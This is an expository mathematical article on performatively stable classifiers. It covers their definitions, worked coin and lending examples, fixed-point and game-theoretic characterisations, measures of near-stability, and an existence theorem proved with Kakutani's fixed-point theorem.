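# Performatively stable classifiers: what they are, when they exist, and when linear or convex structure can be assumed

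## What is a performatively stable classifier?

A performatively stable classifier is a prediction rule that is still the best one available after its use has changed the data. The standard example is lending, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) used to introduce the idea in *Performative Prediction*. A lender scores applicants by their risk of default and charges the risky ones more interest. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so some people default who would have paid at a lower rate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) adds that applicants may also change their payment patterns to suit the scoring. In both cases, this year's classifier partly determines the repayment records that the lender uses to train next year's classifier.

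The strength of this feedback varies a good deal. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 144,000 holders of a Mexican credit card. Cutting the annual interest rate from 45% to 15% lowered default by 2.5 percentage points over 26 months, against a base rate of 19%, and had no effect on the newest borrowers. Higher rates therefore do cause some default there, but the effect is modest and much smaller than the 8.6-point drop that regulators at Mexico's central bank had predicted. Reactions to a known scoring rule can have a larger effect. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes an experiment that paid people in Kenya according to how an app classified their phone use. Disclosing the rule cut the predictive performance of standard models by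 23% on average.

A prediction is called performative if it alters what it predicts. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologise" is performative because it makes the apology. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the concern about such predictions to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it described. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecast can come true even after publication, provided that the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. In machine learning, a performatively stable classifier is similar to such a forecast.

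### The definitions

A classifier here is a list of numbers θ, such as the weights that a credit score puts on income and past payments. Its output may be a probability or a yes or no. A lender chooses θ from a set Θ of allowed lists. A record z = (x, y) pairs an applicant's features x with an outcome y, say 1 for default and 0 for repayment. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the classifier θ does on the record z, and is commonly the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The expected loss is the average of ℓ over a population of records. In ordinary supervised learning, the goal is to find the θ that minimizes the expected loss on one fixed population.

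Performative prediction replaces the fixed population with a distribution map D, which assigns to each deployed classifier θ the distribution D(θ) of records that the lender sees after deploying it. The lender usually does not know the map and can only deploy a classifier and observe the resulting records. In the basic framework, D(θ) does not depend on earlier deployments, so the same classifier always produces the same distribution. This is a simplification, since applicants may well remember last year's classifier.

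With the data depending on the classifier, there are two expected losses to keep apart. Suppose the lender has deployed θ and wants to know how some candidate θ' would do on the resulting records. The answer is the decoupled risk,

DPR(θ, θ') = expected value of ℓ(z; θ') when z comes from D(θ).

A lender who backtests a new model on existing loans is estimating a decoupled risk. The performative risk is the loss that a classifier incurs on its own data, after its own deployment:

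PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ).

(Perdomo and colleagues write the deployed classifier first, as here. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, put it second.)

The two central definitions now take a line each. A classifier θ_S is performatively stable if

DPR(θ_S, θ_S) ≤ DPR(θ_S, θ') for every θ' in Θ,

and a classifier θ_O is performatively optimal if

DPR(θ_O, θ_O) ≤ DPR(θ', θ') for every θ' in Θ.

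The two definitions differ only on their right-hand sides, where stability keeps the data fixed as the classifier varies and optimality lets the data change with the classifier. A stable classifier therefore does at least as well as every alternative on the records the lender actually has. An optimal classifier, judged on the records that follow its own deployment, does at least as well as any alternative judged on the records that would follow that alternative's deployment. So no stable classifier has a lower performative risk than an optimal one. If the map D is constant, meaning that nobody reacts to the classifier, both definitions reduce to ordinary supervised learning. In general, though, neither property implies the other, as a small example from Perdomo and colleagues shows.

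### A biased coin that reacts to its forecast

Let the feature X be either +1 or −1, and let the outcome Y equal 1 with probability 1/2 + (m + sθ)X. The classifier predicts the probability 1/2 + θX, with θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared error (Y − 1/2 − θX)². Here m is the strength of the link between X and Y without any forecast, and s is how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast. When s is positive, a forecast further from 1/2 makes the outcome it favours more likely. We assume that m and s are both positive and that m + s is below 1/2, which keeps the probability that Y = 1 between 0 and 1.

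Suppose the forecaster has deployed θ and tests a candidate θ' on the resulting data. Given X, the outcome has mean 1/2 + (m + sθ)X. Because X² is always 1, its variance is 1/4 − (m + sθ)², and the candidate misses the mean by (m + sθ − θ')X. Expected squared error is variance plus squared miss, so

DPR(θ, θ') = [1/4 − (m + sθ)²] + (m + sθ − θ')².

The square bracket is noise, the part of the loss that no forecaster could remove from these data. The last term is misfit. To find the stable classifier, hold θ fixed and choose the best θ'. Only the misfit depends on θ', and it vanishes at θ' = m + sθ. Stability means that this best choice is θ itself, so θ = m + sθ, which gives

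θ_S = m/(1 − s).

For the optimal classifier, set θ' = θ first and minimise afterwards. The performative risk simplifies to

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2mθ + (1 − 2s)θ²,

whose derivative, −2m + 2(1 − 2s)θ, is zero at

θ_O = m/(1 − 2s).

With m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, the stable value is 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.222 and the optimal value is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A forecaster who ignored the feedback would choose 0.2.

| Classifier | θ | Predicted chance of Y = 1 when X = +1 | Actual chance after deployment | Misfit | Noise | Performative risk |
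|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the feedback | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.720 | 0.0004 | 0.2016 | 0.2020 |
| Stable | 0.222 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0 | 0.2006 | 0.2006 |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.725 | 0.0006 | 0.1994 | 0.2000 |

The stable forecast exactly matches the coin that results from it. The optimal forecast is slightly off, at 75% for a coin that ends up at 72.5%, but it has lower loss because overstating the probability makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish these two ways of lowering performative risk: learning fits the data as they are, and steering pushes them towards a distribution that is easier to fit.

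Suppose the forecaster deploys 0.25 and then retrains. On the new data, the value that minimizes loss is m + sθ = 0.225. Its loss in a backtest on those data is 0.1994, compared with 0.2000 for the current value. But once the forecaster deploys 0.225, the coin becomes slightly less lopsided and the loss rises to 0.2005, so retraining makes the loss worse despite the better backtest.

### Why stability is wanted, and what it leaves open

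A performatively stable classifier is a fixed point of retraining, meaning that refitting it on the data it induced returns the same classifier. This is useful in practice because it ends the cycle of retraining. A lender whose model fits its current borrowers badly will refit it, which changes the next set of borrowers and calls for another refit. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, present stability as the way out of this runaway loop.

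A lender can also check for stability with data it already has. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how to do this: collect records under the current classifier, find the classifier with the lowest loss on them, and compare the two. The difference between their losses on those records is the stability gap, and the current classifier is stable if the gap is zero. Farina and Perdomo call a classifier ε-performatively stable when the gap is at most ε. In the coin example the gap equals the misfit, so the optimal classifier, with a gap of 0.0006, is very nearly stable. The lender cannot check for optimality this way, because records collected under one classifier do not generally show how people would respond to a different one. As Kehrenberg and colleagues observe, the lender would have to compare all the allowed classifiers, each on its own induced data.

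A classifier can more easily pass a test on data that it has helped shape. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs cases where the only stable classifier has the highest possible performative risk. For a simple example of how stability and high risk can coincide, suppose that whatever probability a forecaster publishes becomes the true one. A forecast of 1/2 for everybody is then perfectly accurate as a probability, and no other forecast does better on the data that this forecast induces. But its squared loss is 1/4, the largest possible in this world, whereas a forecast of 0 or 1 would have no loss. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) similarly proves that a predictor can pass every statistical test in a very broad class on the outcomes it induces and still explain none of their variation.

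A classifier can also fit its data well while the decisions based on it harm people. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the best predicted survival. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the people it would have helped. They die sooner, the survival gap between the groups widens, and the model separates the groups better than before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues measure discrimination, the ability to rank patients by risk, rather than stability. The warning still applies to stability, which also concerns only the fit between a classifier and its data, and so accounts for harm to patients only if the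 loss includes it.

### Convex sets, convex functions and strong convexity

Most theorems about stable classifiers rely on convexity, which can be a property of sets or of functions. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A disk is convex, but a horseshoe isn't, because the line between its tips crosses the gap. A set of classifiers Θ is convex if, for any θ and θ' in Θ, every blend aθ + (1 − a)θ' with a between 0 and 1 is also in Θ.

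A function f is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, or in symbols

f(aθ + (1 − a)θ') ≤ a f(θ) + (1 − a) f(θ').

The picture is a bowl, possibly with a flat floor. Every low point of such a bowl is a lowest point, which makes minimisation manageable, but a flat floor has many lowest points. Strong convexity rules the flat floor out. A differentiable function is γ-strongly convex, for some γ > 0, if

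f(θ') ≥ f(θ) + ∇f(θ) · (θ' − θ) + (γ/2)‖θ' − θ‖²,

where ∇f(θ) is the gradient, the list of slopes of f at θ. The first two terms on the right describe the flat sheet that touches the bowl at θ, and the last says that the bowl rises away from the sheet at least as fast as a parabola. Imagine a marble in the bowl. If someone tilts a bowl with a flat floor even slightly, the marble rolls right across it; in a well-curved bowl it barely moves. Each deployment changes the data and so tilts the bowl, which is why curvature matters so much more here than in ordinary learning.

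A convex loss does not guarantee a convex performative risk. In the coin example, the loss (Y − 1/2 − θX)² has a second derivative of 2 in θ, so it is γ-strongly convex with γ = 2. The performative risk has a second derivative of 2(1 − 2s), which is 1.6 at s = 0.1, so feedback has reduced the curvature. In the examples of Miller and colleagues, stronger feedback makes the performative risk concave, and the stable classifier maximizes it.

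How much a theorem covers depends partly on its convexity requirements. In their work on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo assume that the loss is strongly convex on every record, while Miller and colleagues need this only for the average loss over each induced distribution. The squared loss of a linear model with several features fails the stricter requirement, because some changes to the weights leave a given record's prediction, and so its loss, unchanged. It can still meet the averaged requirement if the records are varied enough. It also matters which variable the loss is convex in. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, point out that squared error is convex in a neural network's predictions but not necessarily in its parameters.

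### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that a problem of this sort "is linear" or "is convex" might mean any of three things.

One assumption is that the distribution map D, which describes how people respond to the classifier, is linear in the classifier. The simplest case is a location family, in which deploying θ shifts everyone's data by an amount linear in θ. Miller and colleagues note that such maps appear throughout the literature, usually because a researcher has chosen them as a model. The response in the coin example is also linear, since the chance of Y = 1 is a linear function of θ.

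Another is that Θ, the set of classifiers available to the lender, is convex. Whether this holds doesn't depend on what borrowers do. Farina and Perdomo, for instance, assume a convex Θ in their work on minimal deployments but let D be any map, including a discontinuous one. Mofakhami and colleagues assume that the set of prediction functions is convex, rather than the set of parameters. This is a separate assumption because averaging two networks' parameters gives a network of the same design, but there may be no network of that design whose predictions are the average of theirs.

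The remaining claim is that the set of stable classifiers is convex, meaning that any blend of two stable classifiers is also stable. This claim concerns the problem's solutions, which depend on the menu, the response and the loss together.

Small changes to the coin example show that a convex menu, a linear response and a convex set of stable classifiers are separate properties. If the response stays linear, with m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, but only the values 0.2 and 0.3 are allowed, the menu is no longer convex. The set of stable classifiers is still convex, because it contains only 0.2 and a single point counts as a convex set. If the menu is again the full range from 0 to 1 but the response is 0.2 + 0.1θ² instead of 0.2 + 0.1θ, the response is no longer linear, yet there is still exactly one stable value, about 0.204. The response could also jump, as it might if a lender acted only on scores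 above a cutoff. If, with the full menu, the best fit to the data is θ = 0.1 whenever the deployed value is below 0.25 and θ = 0.4 otherwise, then 0.1 and 0.4 are both stable. Their midpoint, 0.25, is on the menu but is not stable, because a forecaster who deploys it and retrains will move to 0.4, so the set of stable classifiers is not convex.

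## Of which map is a stable classifier a fixed point?

A fixed point of a map is an input that the map returns unchanged. Stable classifiers are most obviously the fixed points of retraining. They are also fixed points of an update on data distributions and of a small gradient step, and they are the equilibria of a certain game. These descriptions rest on different assumptions, so it matters which one a theorem uses.

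### Retraining as a map on classifiers

The retraining map G sends a deployed classifier to the one that does best on the data it induced:

G(θ) = the θ' in Θ that minimises DPR(θ, θ').

A classifier θ_S is stable exactly when it minimises DPR(θ_S, θ') over θ', that is, when θ_S = G(θ_S). This equivalence doesn't require convexity or any assumption about how people respond. In the coin example, G(θ) = m + sθ, and its only fixed point is the stable value, 0.222.

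If several classifiers tie for the lowest loss, G(θ) is a set and the condition becomes θ ∈ G(θ). Perdomo and colleagues let G(θ) be any one of the tied classifiers, which is usually harmless but can exclude a stable classifier. In one of their examples, θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is yθ, and every outcome y equals sθ for some positive constant s. A candidate θ' then has loss sθθ' on the data that θ induced. After any positive θ the best candidate is −1, after any negative θ it is 1, and after θ = 0 all candidates have zero loss, so 0 is stable. But a program that breaks ties by returning 1 will send 0 to 1, 1 to −1 and −1 back to 1, and that map has no fixed point. A strongly convex loss on a closed convex Θ has only one minimiser, so this problem does not arise.

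### Retraining as a map on distributions

Each round of retraining has two steps, deploying a classifier and fitting a new one. Write Fit(d) for the classifier in Θ with the lowest expected loss on a distribution d. Then

G(θ) = Fit(D(θ)).

A lender can also start the cycle from its data. It trains on d, deploys the result, and observes a new distribution, so the update is

d → D(Fit(d)).

Each fixed point of one map gives a fixed point of the other. Suppose d is a fixed distribution, so that d = D(Fit(d)), and let θ = Fit(d). Then D(θ) = d, so G(θ) = Fit(D(θ)) = Fit(d) = θ, which makes θ stable. Conversely, suppose θ is stable and let d = D(θ). Then Fit(d) = G(θ) = θ, so D(Fit(d)) = D(θ) = d. Different stable classifiers have different fixed distributions when fits are unique, but can share one when several classifiers fit the same distribution equally well.

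For the coin, distributions differ only in the tilt q in the probability 1/2 + qX. Training on a coin with tilt q gives θ = q, and deploying that classifier changes the tilt to m + sq. The fixed tilt is again m/(1 − s) ≈ 0.222. The two maps have the same formula here only because the classifier can match the coin's probabilities exactly. In lending, the two maps act on very different objects, because credit records have far more detail than any credit score has weights. The larger space of distributions still adds no further solutions, since after one round the data always follow D(θ) for some allowed θ.

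Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the self-confirming forecasts of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon using single numbers for both the forecast ŷ and the outcome R(ŷ) it causes. The condition is then just ŷ = R(ŷ), with no fitting step. A lender, by contrast, has to choose one classifier from a limited family to fit a whole population, and Fit describes that step.

### The gradient condition

When the loss is convex, stability has a local form that one can check from slopes at a single point. Define

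S(θ) = expected value of ∇ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(θ),

where ∇ is the gradient in the classifier's parameters. In words, deploy θ, collect the records, and average the slope of the loss at θ over them. Because S assigns an arrow to every θ, it is a vector field. If Θ and the loss are both convex, θ_S is stable exactly when

S(θ_S) · (θ' − θ_S) ≥ 0 for every θ' in Θ.

A condition of this kind is a variational inequality. It means that no allowed direction leads downhill from θ_S if the data stay fixed.

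The proof, which Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, write out in full, is short. Suppose the inequality holds. A convex function lies above its tangent, so for every θ'

DPR(θ_S, θ') ≥ DPR(θ_S, θ_S) + S(θ_S) · (θ' − θ_S) ≥ DPR(θ_S, θ_S),

and θ_S is stable. Now suppose that the inequality fails for some θ'. Move a small fraction a of the way from θ_S towards θ'. The new point is in Θ because Θ is convex, and the loss on the current data changes by about a S(θ_S) · (θ' − θ_S), which is negative. So θ_S was not the best classifier on its own data.

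Only the first half of this proof uses the convexity of the loss. Without convexity, every stable classifier still satisfies the inequality, but unstable ones may too. In an example from Farina and Perdomo, θ lies between 0 and 1, every record z equals the deployed θ, and the loss of a classifier θ' is 1 − (z − θ')². The slope of the loss at the deployed classifier is always zero, so every θ satisfies the inequality. But each θ has the highest possible loss on its own data, so none is stable.

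If θ_S is in the interior of Θ, the inequality reduces to S(θ_S) = 0. If θ_S is on the boundary, S(θ_S) can be nonzero. Suppose the coin forecaster may only use values from 0 to 0.21. The best fit to the data induced by 0.21 would be 0.221, which is outside this range, so 0.21 is stable. The slope of the loss is still nonzero at 0.21, but the loss decreases only towards values the forecaster can't use.

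### What the field S leaves out

The field S takes the slope of the loss while holding the data fixed. It does not differentiate D, and so it is generally not the gradient of the performative risk. For the coin,

S(θ) = 2(1 − s)θ − 2m,

whereas the slope of the performative risk is 2(1 − 2s)θ − 2m. The difference, −2sθ, is the effect of steering. At the stable value of 0.222, S is zero but the performative risk still has a slope of −0.044, so a slightly bolder forecast would lower it. At the optimal value of 0.25, S is 0.05 and the steering term is −0.05.

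Leaving out the derivative of D is what makes S practical to estimate, since the lender needs only records collected under the current classifier. Perdomo and colleagues study a procedure called repeated gradient descent, which replaces full retraining with a single step,

θ → the point of Θ nearest to θ − ηS(θ),

where η is a small positive step size. This is another map with the right fixed points. The nearest point of a convex set to an outside point p is the q in the set from which no allowed direction leads closer to p, or in symbols (p − q) · (θ' − q) ≤ 0 for every θ' in Θ. Setting p = θ − ηS(θ) and q = θ gives back the variational inequality. For the coin, a step size of 1/2 sends θ to m + sθ, so there the gradient step and full retraining are the same map.

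One might hope to find stable classifiers by minimising some other function that has S as its gradient. With one parameter this works. The coin's S is the slope of (1 − s)θ² − 2mθ, and the stable value minimises that function. With two or more parameters there may be no such function. Suppose the loss is ½‖θ − z‖² and the average record is s(θ₂, −θ₁). Then

S(θ) = (θ₁ − sθ₂, θ₂ + sθ₁).

If S were a gradient, the slope of its first component in θ₂ would equal the slope of its second component in θ₁. These slopes are −s and s, so S is not the gradient of any function unless s is zero. Setting s = −1 gives the field of a game in which one player picks x to minimise x²/2 + xy − y²/2 and the other picks y to maximise it. *Solving Hidden Monotone Variational Inequalities with Surrogate Losses* (D'Orazio, Vucetic and colleagues, 2024) uses this game to show that a method which is safe for minimising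 a loss can diverge on a variational inequality.

The mismatch comes from the population's response. In *Stochastic Approximation with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, Cutler, Díaz and Drusvyatskiy (2022) split the matrix of slopes of S into a static part, the curvature of the loss on frozen data, and a dynamic part, which comes from the data moving. The static part is always symmetric, as a gradient requires, but the dynamic part need not be. They plot an example with average record s(θ₂, θ₁), without the minus sign, where the two cross-slopes agree.

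If the data distribution were fixed at D(θ_S), finding θ_S would be an ordinary minimisation problem. D(θ_S) is not known in advance, but *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions* (2020) shows that, under mild conditions, the usual sampling algorithms behave like inexact versions of themselves running on that fixed problem.

The variational inequality also covers several learners at once. Cutler and colleagues stack the gradients of all the learners' losses into one vector and apply the same condition to it. *Stochastic Saddle Point Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2022) does this for problems in which one set of decisions minimises an objective and another maximises it.

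### Nash and Stackelberg equilibria

A stable classifier θ is the learner's best reply to the distribution d that the population produces in response to θ, so θ = Fit(d) and d = D(θ). Anagnostides and colleagues read stability as a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs.

This reading is literal in strategic classification, where people change their features to get a better score. In a credit simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, an applicant with features x chooses new features x' to maximise

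−θ · x' − ‖x' − x‖²/(2s).

The first term rewards a low default score, and the second penalizes changing features. A larger s makes the penalty smaller. Setting the derivative to zero gives x' = x − sθ, so each applicant shifts every feature in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. The simulation applies this shift only to features that people can change, such as the number of open credit lines, and not to age. The lender's best reply is to refit on the shifted features.

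In other cases the game is more of an analogy. A borrower who defaults because the interest rate is too high isn't choosing a best reply to the lender. One can always define a second player whose best reply to θ is D(θ), but this adds nothing to the fixed-point condition.

Performative optimality corresponds to a different kind of game, a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, commits to a choice and the other then responds. A lender who leads knows that deploying θ will produce D(θ), and so minimises the performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues observe that in strategic classification the Stackelberg equilibria are exactly the performative optima. Miller and colleagues point to earlier work in economics that similarly compares fixed points of retraining with the best rule for an institution.

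The two equilibria differ in commitment. Once the coin forecaster has deployed 0.25, 0.225 fits the current data better. A Stackelberg leader stays at 0.25 because the data would change again after the switch, while a Nash player moves to 0.225. An institution that refits its models on a fixed schedule therefore cannot keep an optimal classifier unless that classifier is also stable, however well the institution understands its population.

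A lender can't always set the order of play by announcing its classifier first. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order depends on how often each side adapts. If the learner updates much faster than people do, the people lead and the learner follows. In some standard settings, both sides prefer this reversal. The distribution map D therefore includes an assumption about timing, namely that the population responds to the classifier.

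### When the population has a memory

So far the same classifier has always produced the same data. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, drop this assumption. They let the next distribution depend on the current one as well as on the classifier:

next d = Tr(d, θ).

An applicant who has already opened a new credit line to please last year's model, for instance, starts this year from a different position. It no longer makes sense to call a classifier stable by itself, because its data depend on what came before. What can be stable is a pair (d, θ) such that

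Tr(d, θ) = d and θ = Fit(d).

Under the first condition, continued use of θ doesn't change the data, and under the second, refitting doesn't change θ. The pairs (d, θ) that meet both conditions are the fixed points of the map that sends (d, θ) to the new distribution Tr(d, θ) and the classifier fitted to that distribution.

Does the population ever settle if the lender keeps deploying the same classifier? Brown and colleagues give a sufficient condition in terms of the Wasserstein-1 distance W₁, which is the smallest average distance that records have to move to turn one distribution into another. They assume that for some L below 1,

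W₁(Tr(d, θ), Tr(d', θ')) ≤ L‖θ − θ'‖ + L W₁(d, d').

With the same θ on both sides, the first term on the right vanishes. The distance between two populations with different histories then shrinks by at least a factor L in every round, so the data converge to a distribution d_θ that depends only on θ. A stable pair is therefore a stable classifier for the long-run distribution map θ → d_θ, together with its data.

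A stable pair may not exist even if the data settle under every fixed classifier. In an example from the same work, every outcome equals a single number d, the loss is squared error so that Fit(d) = d, and the next outcome is 1 + Ld + Lθ, where θ can be any number from 1 upwards. If L = 0.6, deploying any θ forever brings the outcome to 2.5 + 1.5θ, which is always larger than θ. Each refit therefore raises the classifier, which raises the outcome, without end. Raising θ by one unit raises the next outcome by only 0.6, but it raises the long-run outcome by L/(1 − L) = 1.5, because each outcome also depends on the previous one. The long-run effect can therefore exceed 1 even though L is below 1. In general, d_θ moves by at most L/(1 − L) per unit of θ, and Brown and colleagues' condition for retraining to converge uses this larger number in place of L.

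In other cases memory changes only the route. Suppose that each round a share δ of the population responds to the current classifier and the rest stay as they were, so that

Tr(d, θ) = (1 − δ)d + δD(θ).

For any positive δ, the only distribution that θ leaves unchanged is D(θ), so the stable classifiers are the same as without memory. But the stability check works only once the data have settled. In the coin example with δ = 1/2, suppose the coin starts at the tilt of 0.2 that it has without any forecast, and a forecaster deploys the stable value of 0.222. The tilt goes to 0.211, then 0.217, then 0.219. A forecaster who ran the check after one round would find a best fit of 0.211 and wrongly conclude that the classifier was unstable.

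The data distribution may also change for reasons unrelated to the classifier. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) lets the distribution depend on both time and the classifier. Each time step then has its own retraining map with its own stable classifier, and the task becomes tracking a moving fixed point.

### Measuring how close a classifier is to stable

With finite data, nobody finds an exactly stable classifier, so researchers prove theorems and design algorithms for nearly stable ones. There are three common ways to measure how far a classifier is from being stable, each based on one of the descriptions above.

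- **Stability gap:** as before, the saving in loss from refitting, which is now DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(θ, G(θ)) in symbols.
- **First-order gap:** the largest value of S(θ) · (θ − θ') over all θ' in Θ. This is the saving one would predict by extending the current slope in a straight line across the whole menu.
- **Retraining distance:** ‖θ − G(θ)‖, or how far refitting moves the parameters.

For a strongly convex loss, all three quantities are zero at a stable classifier and positive everywhere else. Where they are positive, they can rank classifiers differently, as in the coin example with m = 0.2, s = 0.1 and a menu from 0 to 1.

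| Deployed θ | G(θ) | Retraining distance | Stability gap | First-order gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 0.220 | 0.020 | 0.0004 | 0.0320 |
| 0.222 | 0.222 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.250 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.0006 | 0.0125 |

0.200 is closer to stable than 0.250 by distance and by loss, but further away by the first-order gap, because its downhill direction is to the right, where the menu extends for another 0.8. The first-order gap thus depends on classifiers that nobody would consider deploying.

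If the loss is convex, its tangent lies on or below it, so the stability gap is at most the first-order gap. If the loss is γ-strongly convex, the stability gap is at least (γ/2) times the square of the retraining distance; in the coin example, where γ = 2, the two are equal. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that, under the same condition, a first-order gap of ε implies a retraining distance below √(ε/γ). Conversely, they prove that if the gradient changes at a rate of at most β as θ changes, a retraining distance of r implies a first-order gap below r(βR + g), where R is the diameter of Θ and g is the length of the gradient at G(θ). Under these conditions, the three measures can differ in size, but if one approaches zero, so do the others.

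If the loss is merely convex, a small stability gap does not guarantee a small first-order gap. Farina and Perdomo (2026) construct a problem in which the stability gap is arbitrarily small while the first-order gap is at least 1/2. Parameters and records both lie between 0 and 1, and every record equals the deployed θ. Suppose θ = 1/2 + α is deployed, for a small α > 0. As a function of the candidate θ', the loss is zero up to 1/2 − α, curves upwards between 1/2 − α and 1/2 + α, and then rises with slope 1. The deployed classifier has loss α and the best candidate has loss 0, so the stability gap is α. But the slope at the deployed classifier is 1, so a linear approximation there gives a loss reduction of 1/2 + α at θ' = 0, which is the first-order gap.

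The loss bends so sharply that, as α shrinks, its slope goes from 0 to 1 over an ever shorter stretch, and no single β bounds the slope's rate of change for every α. With such a bound, a small stability gap does force a small first-order gap. Let e be the first-order gap and θ' the point that attains it. Moving a fraction a of the way towards θ' lowers the loss by at least ae − a²βR²/2, so the stability gap is at least this large. Choosing the a that maximizes this bound shows that e is at most R√(2β × stability gap), or twice the stability gap if that is larger.

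The meaning of "ε-stable" therefore varies between theorems. Farina and Perdomo define it by the stability gap, and Anagnostides and colleagues by the first-order gap. For convex losses, an algorithm that achieves a small first-order gap also achieves a small stability gap. A proof that a small first-order gap is hard to achieve doesn't automatically carry over to the stability gap, but it does, with a different ε, for the quadratic losses that Anagnostides and colleagues use.

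None of the three measures gives the distance to an exactly stable classifier. Suppose θ lies between 0 and 1 and each round of retraining raises it by 0.001 until it reaches 1. Every classifier then has a retraining distance of at most 0.001, but only θ = 1 is stable.

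## When does a stable classifier exist?

The 1954 replies to Morgenstern's objection to economic forecasting use a short argument about continuous curves. The main existence theorem for stable classifiers extends that argument from one number to many parameters.

### The 1954 argument

Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices and distinguished private forecasts, which cannot affect the outcome, from public ones, which can. Simon studied elections, where a forecast may lead voters to support the predicted winner or the predicted loser. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's version, the forecast ŷ and the resulting outcome R(ŷ) both lie between 0 and 1.

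The difference R(ŷ) − ŷ cannot be negative at ŷ = 0, because no outcome is below 0, and it cannot be positive at ŷ = 1, because no outcome is above 1. If R is continuous, the difference must equal zero at some ŷ, and that forecast is correct. On a graph, a continuous R is an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal, where R(ŷ) = ŷ.

The argument works even when a higher forecast lowers the outcome. Suppose voters favour the underdog, so that a candidate with a published forecast of ŷ receives a vote share of 0.7 − 0.4ŷ. A forecast of 60% leads to a share of 46%, and correcting the forecast to 46% leads to a share of 51.6%. But a forecast of 50% is stable, because it leads to a share of exactly 50%.

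As Perdomo points out, the 1954 papers proved that a correct forecast exists but didn't explain how to find one efficiently. In principle, this is not hard when the forecast is a single number. A forecaster can publish 1/2, see whether the outcome is higher or lower, and repeat this in the half of the range where the curve must cross the diagonal. But the method requires publishing many forecasts under unchanged conditions, and it doesn't carry over to classifiers with many parameters.

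There may also be several correct forecasts. Suppose θ is the published share of shops that will accept a new payment app, and each shop accepts it with probability

r(θ) = 3θ² − 2θ³.

This curve is S-shaped: a forecast of 0.25 leads to a share of about 0.16, and a forecast of 0.75 leads to about 0.84. With squared loss, the best fit to the induced data is their mean, so the retraining map is G(θ) = r(θ). The stable values solve 3θ² − 2θ³ = θ, which factors into

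θ(2θ − 1)(θ − 1) = 0.

The solutions are 0, 1/2 and 1. The app fails if everyone expects it to fail and succeeds if everyone expects it to succeed. A forecast of 1/2 is also self-fulfilling, although for any single shop it is no better than a coin toss.

### The general theorem

A classifier with many parameters has no single response curve, and several classifiers may fit the induced data equally well. Perdomo and colleagues handle both complications with a theorem from economics. In their result, a performatively stable classifier exists under three conditions:

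- The set Θ of allowed classifiers is convex and compact. Compact means that it is bounded and includes its own boundary.
- The loss ℓ(z; θ) is convex in θ, and it varies continuously with the record z and the parameters θ together.
- The distribution map D is continuous, so a small change in the classifier leads to a small change in the data.

Perdomo and colleagues state the last condition in terms of the sensitivity L, the largest change in D(θ), measured in Wasserstein-1 distance, per unit change in θ. They only require L to be finite. In the payment app example, L is 1.5, the slope of the S-shaped curve at 1/2, where it is steepest. Stable forecasts still exist, even though a small change in the forecast near 1/2 causes a larger change in the response.

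The proof allows for ties, so G(θ) is again a set of best candidates. It runs as follows.

1. Because D and the loss are continuous, the decoupled risk DPR(θ, θ') changes only slightly when θ and θ' change slightly.
2. A continuous function on a compact set has a minimum, so for every deployed θ there is at least one best candidate, and G(θ) is not empty.
3. G(θ) is a convex set. If two candidates tie for the lowest loss, then by convexity the loss of any blend of them is no higher, so the blend ties with them.
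4. G(θ) does not suddenly lose limit points. Take a sequence of deployed classifiers θₙ that approaches θ, with best candidates θ'ₙ that approach θ'. For every rival φ in Θ, DPR(θₙ, θ'ₙ) ≤ DPR(θₙ, φ). In the limit this becomes DPR(θ, θ') ≤ DPR(θ, φ), so θ' is a best candidate for θ.
5. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies to any map that assigns to each point of a compact convex set a non-empty convex subset of that set, without losing limit points in this way. It guarantees a point that belongs to its own assigned subset. Here that means a θ in G(θ), which is a stable classifier.

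If the best candidate is always unique, G is an ordinary continuous function. Kakutani's theorem then reduces to Brouwer's, which guarantees a fixed point for every continuous map from a compact convex set to itself. On the interval from 0 to 1, the 1954 argument about crossing the diagonal proves Brouwer's theorem.

The earlier example with loss yθ shows most clearly why Kakutani's version is needed. The best candidate switches from 1 to −1 as θ passes 0, so the graph of G jumps across the diagonal there. But every candidate ties at θ = 0, so G(0) is the whole interval from −1 to 1. This gives the graph a vertical segment that crosses the diagonal at the stable value, 0.

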